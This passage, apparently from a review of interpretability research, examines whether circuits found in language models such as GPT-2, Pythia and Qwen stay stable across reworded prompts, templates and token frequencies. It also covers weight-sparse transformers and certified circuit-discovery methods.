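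Wu and Barez checked whether the successful circuits have anything in common by comparing 500-edge circuits for one randomly chosen IOI question. Some came from the question and its variations, and another came from scores averaged over 1,000 questions. All of them shared 66 edges, whereas even three random circuits of this size would share only about 0.1 edges on average. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one found from the original question.

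This supports the idea of a common core, but only for one question. The researchers also used nine other randomly selected IOI sentences as the variations, rather than paraphrases. The 66 edges common to all the circuits make up 13% of each. That number can only fall or stay the same as more circuits are compared, so any two circuits may share many more edges.

### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in ways that affect how much change they can detect.

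| Study | What changes in the prompt | Source of each circuit | What the comparison counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Tonin and Cevher | Sentence structure and wording | One prompt | Edges |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording and language | One prompt | Edges with the direction of their signals |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Wording of instructions and labels | Average over many pairs | Edges |
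| Wu and Barez | The whole IOI sentence | One prompt, plus one average | Edges common to all circuits |

The most important difference is probably which part of the prompt the researchers changed. A new agreement template can move the noun that decides the verb, and a new name order moves the answer. The model then has to find the relevant information elsewhere. Paraphrasing a judge's instructions leaves the text being judged and the kind of answer unchanged, so there is less reason for the circuit to change. Pythia is an exception, since its IOI circuits varied with the wording even when the names stayed in the same order.

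Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose half of the prompts in a dataset use one set of 50 edges and the other half use a completely different set of 50. Any large random sample would contain both kinds of prompt, so a search for the 100 edges with the highest average scores would find the same circuit every time. The stable circuits for judgement tasks are therefore compatible with groups of prompts that use different circuits within each task. To find such groups, researchers would have to trace the prompts separately, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher did, and accept more noise in each circuit.

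How similar two circuits appear also depends on whether one compares their components or the connections and signals between them. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on IOI sentences in which both names recur, they found the same important heads, while Franco and colleagues found that simply changing the order of the names changed the signals reaching one of those heads. Both results can be true of the same model. Similarly, in the judge study, circuits for different judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B overlapped less in their specific edges than in the smaller Qwen model, but still used largely the same components.

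The overlap between circuits found for different wordings is hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuit varies when the wording stays the same. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits found on two halves of the data overlap by 0.435 when the task is judging the quality of an answer, so an overlap of 0.44 after rewording would be unremarkable. When the task is judging grammaticality, the circuits from the two halves overlap by 0.756, so an overlap of 0.44 after rewording would be strong evidence that the wording had changed the circuit.

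## Whether circuits with different edges compute different things

When two searches return circuits with few edges in common, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the searches may have picked different parts of one redundant mechanism. Transfer tests and other interventions can help distinguish these cases.

### Many exact explanations of one tiny network

Researchers can check every possible explanation only in very small networks. Méloux and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper, separate from the one on reworded prompts. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. They listed all valid explanations in two ways. The first was to find circuits and work out which algorithm each could be carrying out. The second was to start from an algorithm and look for places in the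 network that could implement it.

Both approaches produced many explanations. A single network contained several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal causes and effects. The number of explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. This problem is called non-identifiability, because the evidence is not enough to identify a single explanation.

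Two circuits can compute the same thing even if they have different edges. Suppose a network computes the same value in two neurons and outputs "true" if at least one of them is active. Either neuron, with its connections, forms a circuit that makes no errors. These two circuits share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten filler words and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target word next, as an induction head would. In the corrupted prompts, random words replace the second copy of the five words.

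Only the words' frequency in the models' training text varied. Each of four frequency bands contained 703 lower-case words, matched for length across the bands, and a control condition drew from all four in proportion to frequency. Niu and colleagues had found in 2025 that models copy rare words less accurately, which gave some reason to expect a difference. The four larger models still copied at least 92.9% of targets correctly in every band. The smallest copied only 30% correctly in the band of rarest words and 67% in the band of most common words.

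The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, an automatic search that removes an edge if patching it barely changes the output. They ran it on three fresh samples of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. The average Jaccard indices for edges were as follows.

| Model | Two samples from the same band | Samples from different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
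| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Changing the band lowered the overlap in every model. The effect is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the disagreement between two samples from the same band. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also somewhat bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, they contained 3.2% of the model's edges for the rarest words and 2.5% for the most common.

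### Running each circuit on the other bands

The circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own.

| Model | Accuracy on the circuit's own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 86% |

These averages do not seem to hide failures on particular prompts. In the four larger models, any two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts, and this was slightly more common for circuits from different bands than for circuits from the same band.

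However, transfer worked better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits from the rarer bands are larger and contain most of the edges that the smaller ones use. That is plausible, but it means that the smaller circuits lack something that matters for rare words, so the 75 circuits are not all interchangeable, even if they belong to one mechanism.

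To find out what the differing edges do, the researchers separated a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, from edges found in only one. They added one band's specific edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

This ratio was between 0.81 and 0.97. It would be close to 0 if the specific edges did something that only their own band needs. In Pythia-1.4B, the specific edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges added 1 point. The specific edges could not do the task alone, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three samples. The strict core seems to lack some necessary connections that many different sets of edges can supply.

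A less strict core, made up of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, supports this. In the four larger models, it closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the strict core and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core had kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The shared edges also include the familiar copying mechanism, since all 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that showed the induction pattern on these prompts belong to the strict core.

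Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that circuits look specialised for certain inputs but do not work differently. They attribute it to the search having to choose among redundant edges. When they ranked the edges by a separate measure of importance, most of the band-specific ones were too low to fit in a circuit of that size, while the core edges ranked well above the cutoff.

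A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for the edges' own band remained in all five models. The researchers attribute it to resample ablation, because it almost vanished under zero ablation. This explanation is not very convincing for the three largest models, where zero ablation did so much damage that the edges added less than half a point on any band. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, though not statistically significant. The edges may therefore still work slightly better on their own band for reasons other than the ablation method.

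The main result also holds for EAP-IG, a faster gradient-based search that selected quite different edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 against the ACDC circuits. The EAP-IG circuits had no consistent advantage on their own band, and the largest difference was 4.6 points. They needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuits to reach half of the model's accuracy.

### Swapping activations between bands

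In another test, the researchers ran the full model, rather than the circuits, on two prompts with different targets, and replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with its value from the other. If the model then produces the target of the prompt that the activation came from, later layers can use the swapped activation as well as they use the original.

In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time at the best layer, with almost no difference between prompt pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands. But the best layer was always late, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then, the residual stream probably already favours the target, so the swap would transfer the answer regardless of which route had computed it. The result is therefore good evidence that the last layers treat the bands alike, but weaker evidence about earlier steps.

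The bands do differ in how early the prediction settles. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled 61–72% of the way through the model for common words and 78–90% for rare ones. They found the same delay in the full models and in the circuits, and do not know what causes it.

### Why keeping a node's other edges inflates the score

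Bayat Makou and colleagues got these results with edge-level testing, which preserves only the edges that the search selected. Source-level testing would have hidden much of the difference between the circuits. For example, if head A can send its output to B, C and D, two searches might find circuits that differ only in which of these edges they keep.

| Edge | Circuit 1, edge-level | Circuit 2, edge-level | Either circuit, source-level |
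|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | clean | corrupted | clean |
| A to C | corrupted | clean | clean |
| A to D | corrupted | corrupted | clean |

Under source-level testing, the two circuits become the same subgraph. They must get the same score on any prompt, so a successful transfer is not evidence about their edges. The test also includes the edge from A to D, which neither search selected.

Source-level testing, which keeps every outgoing edge of a circuit's nodes, can greatly inflate the circuit's accuracy. The strict core of Pythia-1.4B scored about 12% when the researchers kept only its own edges and about 97% at source level, an increase of 85 percentage points. The increase for Pythia-70M's strict core was 22 points. The inflation was so large because the strict core has few edges but touches many nodes, so source-level testing restores much of the network around it. A full circuit has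 less room to gain because it already scores well at edge level.

Source-level testing is still reasonable for claims about which heads matter, but it cannot support a claim that the heads are connected in the same way. Most of the comparisons between tasks, including the one between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, made the first kind of claim.

### A task with two known mechanisms

Every circuit would also appear to work everywhere if the transfer test could not detect differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a task with two mechanisms. The first token of each prompt determines which of two rules the model has to follow. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

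The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling most of the attention heads damaged only the copying rule, and disabling most of the MLP layers damaged only the memorised one. They then ran their usual search and transfer tests on these six.

| | New sample, same rule | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Circuit's accuracy | nearly 100% | 57.7% |

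The score compares only the two rules' answers, so guessing would give 50%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. The method can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, but copying through attention and recalling a table through MLP layers are about as different as two mechanisms can be. The control doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text.

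### Agreement, and what the word bands leave out

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, using sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They compared three frequency bands matched for word length. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99, and circuits did at most 1.9 percentage points better on their own band than on the others. Only the difference in Pythia-410M remained significant after correction for testing five models. The edges that appeared in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

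This replication confirms that circuits transfer, but the circuits appeared less specialized. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and slightly more in Pythia-410M. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits for the most common nouns transferred better to rarer nouns than the reverse. This fits the view that circuit size caused the uneven transfer in the copying task.

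Neither experiment varied sentence structure. Every copying prompt had the same 21 positions, with the target in the same place, so the task never required copying from another position. The closest the researchers came was to remove the ten filler words, which left the rule and the word order unchanged. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the short and long prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.54. The short-prompt circuit scored 80.4% on long prompts, and the long-prompt circuit scored 88.9% on short ones. Each circuit's score was within 4 points of its score on its own prompts.

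The search also includes or excludes each edge at all token positions together. If a model used the same edge at different positions for two kinds of prompt, the circuits would look identical and transfer well. These tests also wouldn't detect a difference in the signals passing along one edge. Franco and colleagues found such a difference at a mover head when the names in an IOI sentence changed places. Good transfer between rare and common words is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles reworded sentences.

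### One agreement route in several sentence structures

Other researchers have changed the structure. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a small set of parts that controls subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. They used prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are".

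Their circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to its number, head 13.7 carries this information to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb. To test it, the researchers measured *G*, the log probability of the verb that fits the original prompt minus that of the other verb:

necessity = (G(original) − G(circuit averaged)) / G(original)

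sufficiency = (G(original) − G(circuit swapped)) / (G(original) − G(other prompt))

Averaging is mean ablation. Swapping replaces the circuit's activations with those from the prompt that has the other subject. On the original template, G was 3.48 for the original prompt and −3.48 for the other one. Swapping only the circuit's activations lowered G to −2.29, so the model preferred the wrong verb. This drop was 5.77 of the 6.96 difference between the prompts, giving a sufficiency of 83%.

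They then tested the same circuit on other structures and on sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The cost of construction is".

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject (original) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about what the subject does | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause about what is done to the subject | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
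| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also kept its effect under most small changes to the templates and with new subjects and verbs. Activations taken from one template could control the verb in another. This result is more informative than comparing edges because it shows that the same neurons and head carry a usable signal in sentences with different structures.

It failed when the researchers added an adverb to the end of the template. The prompts end just before the verb, so an added adverb would make the model predict the verb at a different kind of token. This may be why the neurons at the end of the prompt no longer worked, but that is a guess. Activations from sentences with nothing between subject and verb also transferred poorly to other templates, perhaps because no head has to move the subject's number from an earlier position.

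These results are compatible with the template groups that *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports for agreement. Yao and colleagues left the rest of the model running, so they showed that one route strongly influences the verb in several structures, but each structure may also use other routes. They say that other parts of Pythia-1B also carry agreement information. Their four templates didn't include sentences like "The guards said the author", where another noun and verb come before the subject.

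The route can also change during training while the task stays the same. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B chose the right verb in both sentences of a pair 99.0% of the time, mainly through heads 15.7 and 15.2. By the end of training, accuracy was 94.8% and head 13.7 had replaced them as the main contributor. Many of the neurons that register whether the subject is singular or plural remained important, but they now fed a different head. Circuits for the same model at different stages of training would therefore have different edges but still carry the same information.

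### Errors that survive a rewording

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases directly, on the larger models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for the parts that make a model get a type of arithmetic problem wrong. Their "error circuit" is a set of rows in the MLP weight matrices, chosen so that switching them off corrects the mistakes. Unlike the other circuits discussed here, it contains no attention heads or edges and is not meant to do the task alone.

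For each model, Liu and colleagues made five sets of 100 problems that share a pattern of reasoning, such as finding an average after dropping the lowest value. For each set, they found an error circuit containing less than 1% of the rows. They then had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrite every problem, changing the sentence structure and the order of the story but keeping the names, numbers and answer. Finally, they switched off the original error circuit and tested the model on the reworded problems.

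| Model | Average gain, original wording | Average gain, new wording | Range, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 points | 15 points | 8–23 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75 points | 46 points | 18–66 points |

Accuracy rose in all ten cases, so the circuits do not depend entirely on one wording. The gains are too large to come from a general improvement in arithmetic, since switching off the same rows changed accuracy on a standard set of school problems by at most 2 points. But in Qwen3-8B, rewording the prompt removed most of the benefit.

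For four of the sets, Liu and colleagues also searched again using the new wording.

| Model and problem type | Nothing switched off | Circuit from original wording | Circuit from new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, misleading premise | 28% | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, tracking a changing quantity | 17% | 25% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distance from a target | 25% | 60% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, percentage risk | 26% | 92% | 96% |

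On the last type, the old circuit was almost as good as the new one, which suggests that the same computation causes the error in both wordings. The gaps for Qwen3-8B are harder to interpret, because the rewording may change which rows cause the error, or each search may find rows that suit the problems it was given. The accuracy figures include problems used in the search, which favours the new circuits.

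The successful transfers have a similar weakness. Because the rewritten problems keep their numbers and answers, an error circuit fitted to those answers could help again on the new wording without capturing the general mistake. On the original wording, random sets of rows put through the same search procedure averaged at most 13.5%, far below the 90–95% of the real circuits. Even without the same control on the new wording, a gain of 66 points is convincing, but a gain of 8 points could come from disturbing the model in almost any way.

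### Evidence that some differences are real

A circuit can also have the opposite effect on another prompt. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, patching the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was meant to make the model favour plural verbs, but on "The teachers the parent" it made the model favour singular ones.

If the two circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, the prediction should not move in the wrong direction. A circuit that only lacked a few useful edges would usually move it too little. A plausible reason for the reversal is that the noun that determines the verb's form comes early in the first prompt and last in the second. In the second prompt, edges that carry the number of an early noun would carry the wrong noun's number.

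This case involves only one pair of prompts, and each circuit came from a single prompt, which makes the selection of edges noisy. A partial circuit can also reverse a prediction if it includes edges through which a distracting noun influences the output but omits the edges that normally outweigh them. The example supports the warning about editing circuits, but it does not establish how often circuits reverse predictions.

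Sun found in 2025 that the stability of a model's circuits across inputs predicts how well the model generalises. Some of the variation between circuits therefore probably reflects how the model handles different inputs, since arbitrary choices in the search alone would give little reason to expect such a link. But difficult inputs could also produce the link by making both the search noisier and the model less accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Sun did not test whether the circuits that differed also worked differently. They also cite a 2025 study by Mahaut and Franzon, which found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through qualitatively different computations.

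### Telling the two readings apart

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits for the same task might differ between two sets of prompts. The search may be unstable, several minimal subgraphs may fit equally well, or the model may contain independent routes that can each perform the task. Their evidence supports the first two. Establishing the third would require disabling one route in the full model, then the other, and then both.

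The same kind of experiment could settle whether the two groups of agreement templates use different mechanisms:

1. Search several times within each group and keep the edges that recur, so that differences between the groups are not just differences between samples.
2. Run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts with edge-level testing, and compare it with random circuits of the same size. The two circuits should also be equally large, since a larger one may transfer better simply because it contains more of the model.
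3. Add the missing edges to a circuit that fails, a few at a time, to find out which step it lacks.
4. Disable each group's specific edges in the full model and measure the damage on both groups.

If disabling each group's edges harms performance only on that group, the model depends on different parts for the two kinds of sentence. If removing either set does little harm but removing both does much more, the sets can replace each other. The second step cannot settle the question alone, because a circuit may fail on new prompts when the ablation removes information the full model would have had. It may also succeed for the wrong reason, as the IOI circuit did on sentences in which both names repeat. Researchers should check whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors and the strength of its preferences, as well as its correct answers.

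Swapping activations at an intermediate step would provide information that the edges cannot. For subject-verb agreement, a researcher could take the "plural" signal that a head writes in one kind of sentence and insert it into the other kind. If the verb changes as expected, the later parts of the model use the same signal in both, even if different heads supplied it. For some templates, the model may well use one mechanism to choose the verb but different ways of finding the noun that determines it.

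## Attempts to obtain circuits that hold across inputs

Some researchers have responded to unstable circuits by training models whose computations are simpler. Others have changed the search to keep only edges that recur, or no longer expect one circuit to explain a whole task.

### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream, so the model can easily spread one concept over many neurons. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) discouraged this by training models in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Each neuron then has only a few connections, and spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

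The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with ordinary matrices and gradually reduce the share of weights they keep, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because training still computes an update for it.

Gao and colleagues' circuits are much finer-grained than circuits of heads and MLP layers. A node is one neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or a read from or write to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. For each of 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept the prediction error below a fixed level when all other nodes were held at their average values. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller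 than those in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so those nodes are necessary for the task.

One of these circuits closes a string in Python. After `print("hello`, the model should produce a double quote, and after `print('hello`, a single one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer writes two signals at the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
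2. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 forms a query that is always positive. It uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second signal, whose sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

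A second circuit gave Gao and colleagues a chance to predict how the model would behave on new inputs. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. Roughly,

depth signal = number of open brackets / number of tokens

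Two open brackets average to 0.20 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. A long nested list should therefore make the model close only one bracket, and unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list should make it close two. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Predicting these failures from the mechanism is stronger evidence for it than a high faithfulness score.

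Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a competitive commercial model.

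"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" also tries to use sparse models to study existing dense ones. It trains a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect, and the paper calls these results preliminary.

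### Sparse models given different templates

Even when a circuit for a task is small, the model could use other circuits for the same task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models. But it notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

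In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested whether sparsity causes a model's circuits for different templates to merge. They repeated their two programming tasks, closing quotes and telling "else" from "elif", on the sparse models released by Gao and colleagues, using 16 templates for each task. The table compares the average Jaccard indices for circuits from different templates in the sparse models with those in the dense model.

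| Model | Nonzero weights | Closing quotes | "Else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | nearly all | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse | 14.8 million | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse | 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse | 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights is closest to the dense one in prediction error. Its circuits for different templates overlap less than the dense model's on quotes and about equally on "else", so sparsity brought no benefit at equal ability. But among the sparse models, the overlap grows as the number of nonzero weights falls, which could mean that the templates are starting to share a circuit.

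The comparison between tasks casts doubt on that reading. As the models became sparser, the circuits for the two different tasks also came to overlap more, eventually about as much as those for different quote templates. Closing a string and telling "else" from "elif" require different rules, so a merged rule can't explain this increase. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest that a model with fewer weights may have to use each component for more purposes, which would make any two of its circuits share more edges.

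Suppose the overlap between templates rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while the overlap between unrelated tasks rises from 0.15 to 0.33. The task-specific part of the overlap has then shrunk from 0.15 to 0.02, even though the templates overlap more. The greater overlap between unrelated tasks would also make the model harder to steer, since an edit to a shared component could affect unrelated behaviour.

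Wu, Tonin and Cevher leave open which explanation is right, and the overlap between circuits isn't enough to decide. Their circuits match the model almost perfectly, so many of the edges may be unnecessary and may differ between templates for trivial reasons. In the copying experiments with rare and common words, circuits with different edges performed nearly the same function. Testing the circuit from one quote template on another would show whether that is also true here.

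### A search that can abstain

Wu, Tonin and Cevher also tried to make the search more stable. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and gives each step equal weight, whereas their method, CEAP, weights each step by how far the edge's activation moves. When they searched with several samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template, the CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more. But circuits found with CEAP still differed between templates, so better scoring does not remove those differences.

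Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the dataset. Their procedure can be added to any search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability *p*, and search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears in the circuit.
3. Keep an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, and reject it if it is absent from more than a share τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the final circuit.

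The guarantee covers the edges that the procedure definitely keeps or rejects. With 99.9% confidence, these decisions hold for any dataset that differs from the original by at most *r* changes, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula follows from how random deletion works. Suppose someone adds *r* prompts to the dataset. With probability p^r, the procedure deletes all of them, and the search then runs on the same kind of sample as before. An edge's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. An edge that started above τ keeps its majority if

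τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

and solving this for *r* gives the formula. With τ at 0.95, deleting 60% of the examples protects against one change, and deleting 99% protects against 59.

The proof shows only that an edge keeps its majority, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that a new run would reach the same decision. For example, when *p* is 0.6, an edge that appears in 96% of circuits could fall to 56% after one change. It would still have a majority, but a new run with τ at 0.95 would abstain. An edge just below the threshold could also rise above it, so the complete circuit may change even within the guaranteed range.

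Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on three image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. For GPT-2 small, they used EAP-IG as the underlying search and studied three tasks: IOI, a harder version of IOI with longer prompts, and greater-than. They searched with 100 prompts per task, then tested the circuits on 100 new prompts of the same kind and 100 with added distractions. One of the altered prompts includes "While Nicholas looked around the school, Jennifer talked about the snack" before Nicholas gives the snack away.

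| Test prompts | Full model's accuracy | EAP-IG: accuracy | EAP-IG: edges kept | Certified: accuracy | Certified: edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Harder IOI | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 1.0% |
| IOI, distractions | 98% | 99% | 80% | 100% | 48.7% |
| Harder IOI, distractions | 79% | 85% | 30% | 91% | 29.7% |
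| Greater-than, distractions | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0.8% |

The certified circuits are clearly smaller on most of these tests. The comparison somewhat favours them, because Anani and colleagues chose the values of τ and *p* that gave the best accuracy on each test. On harder IOI with distractions, the circuit is right 91% of the time and the model only 79%. The circuit therefore omits something that causes the model's errors, which makes it a weaker explanation of the model than its accuracy suggests.

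The same problem is more extreme in the image results. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, one full network classified 7% correctly, while its certified circuits classified 94% correctly. The researchers tested each circuit only on images from the class for which they had found it, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score.

### Whether the guarantee covers a new template

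The guarantee for GPT-2 covers between 8 and 59 changes, depending on the settings, so it can cover adding a few prompts from a new template to the original 100, but not replacing all 100. In the main image experiments, with 50 images per class, it covers only one change. Even within these limits, the guarantee applies only to which edges the search selects and does not establish whether the circuit works on the added prompts. The tests with distractions address that question experimentally, but the theorem does not cover them.

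The largest guarantees also depend on very small samples. If the procedure deletes each of 100 prompts independently with 99% probability, each search has one prompt on average, and about 37% of the samples have none. An edge can appear in at most about 63% of the samples if the empty ones don't count, which is below even the lowest threshold of 85%, so the result depends on how the procedure handles empty samples.

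Abstaining improves stability partly by leaving out edges that appear in only some of the circuits. If the search picks arbitrarily between two redundant edges, each may appear in about half of the circuits, and the procedure drops both even if the model needs one of them. The same can happen to edges that matter for only half of the prompts. Anani and colleagues avoid the worst consequences by also checking accuracy, but a dataset with several templates could still yield a stable circuit that omits how the model handles each template.

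### A prompt, a template or a task

Another response is to limit what each circuit is meant to explain. *Query Circuits* proposes explaining the model's answer to a single prompt. Its example is a medical system that advises on whether a patient needs surgery. A clinician wants to know what produced the advice for this patient, which an average over other patients could hide. Attribution graphs also explain one prompt at a time, but they use substitute features, whereas a query circuit consists of the model's own components.

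An explanation found for one prompt may not hold for the next. Someone who wants to steer the model would have to find a new circuit for each prompt or risk using one that has the wrong effect, as when the circuit for one agreement sentence shifted the verb prediction in the wrong direction in another. Finding a good circuit for a single prompt can also be hard. On astronomy questions from MMLU, circuits found by a standard search method did better than randomly chosen edges only once they included about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's edges.

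Franco and colleagues group similar single-prompt circuits, which Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe as a move from explaining tasks to explaining templates. Explaining a template suits a developer whose software always uses the same sentence frame, because they can find a circuit for that frame and test an edit on it. It is less useful for a chatbot, whose users can phrase a request in many ways. The right groups also depend on the model, since the IOI circuits of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M grouped differently. A list of templates fixed in advance may therefore divide the prompts too finely for one model and too coarsely for another.

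Wu, Tonin and Cevher prefer to define a task as all the inputs that engage the same circuit. This definition is attractive for steering, because an edit to a circuit should have similar effects on prompts that use it. They also suggest judging the risk of an edit by how much the circuits for known templates overlap, since more overlap gives a researcher more confidence in the edit.

The definition helps with a new prompt, though, only after someone has identified which circuit the prompt engages. Wu, Tonin and Cevher acknowledge that there is no principled way to tell which templates share a circuit. Comparing edges may separate prompts that the model handles in the same way through redundant connections. Grouping prompts by whether their circuits transfer would avoid some of these false divisions, but it requires many more tests.

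Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that researchers should aim to train models whose circuits do not depend on the template, rather than settle for a separate explanation of each template. They see intelligence as a form of compression. A person can solve every version of a task with one algorithm, so in their view a model that needs several is storing redundant procedures. Template-independent circuits are a reasonable goal for training, but the criticism of current models depends on different circuits carrying out different algorithms, which low overlap between circuits does not establish.

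A description of the computation can be more useful than a set of edges for predicting behaviour on new prompts. Gao and colleagues could predict that long lists in a prompt would mislead their model because they knew that it averages over the context. They could not have learned this from the edges alone, however stable those edges were.
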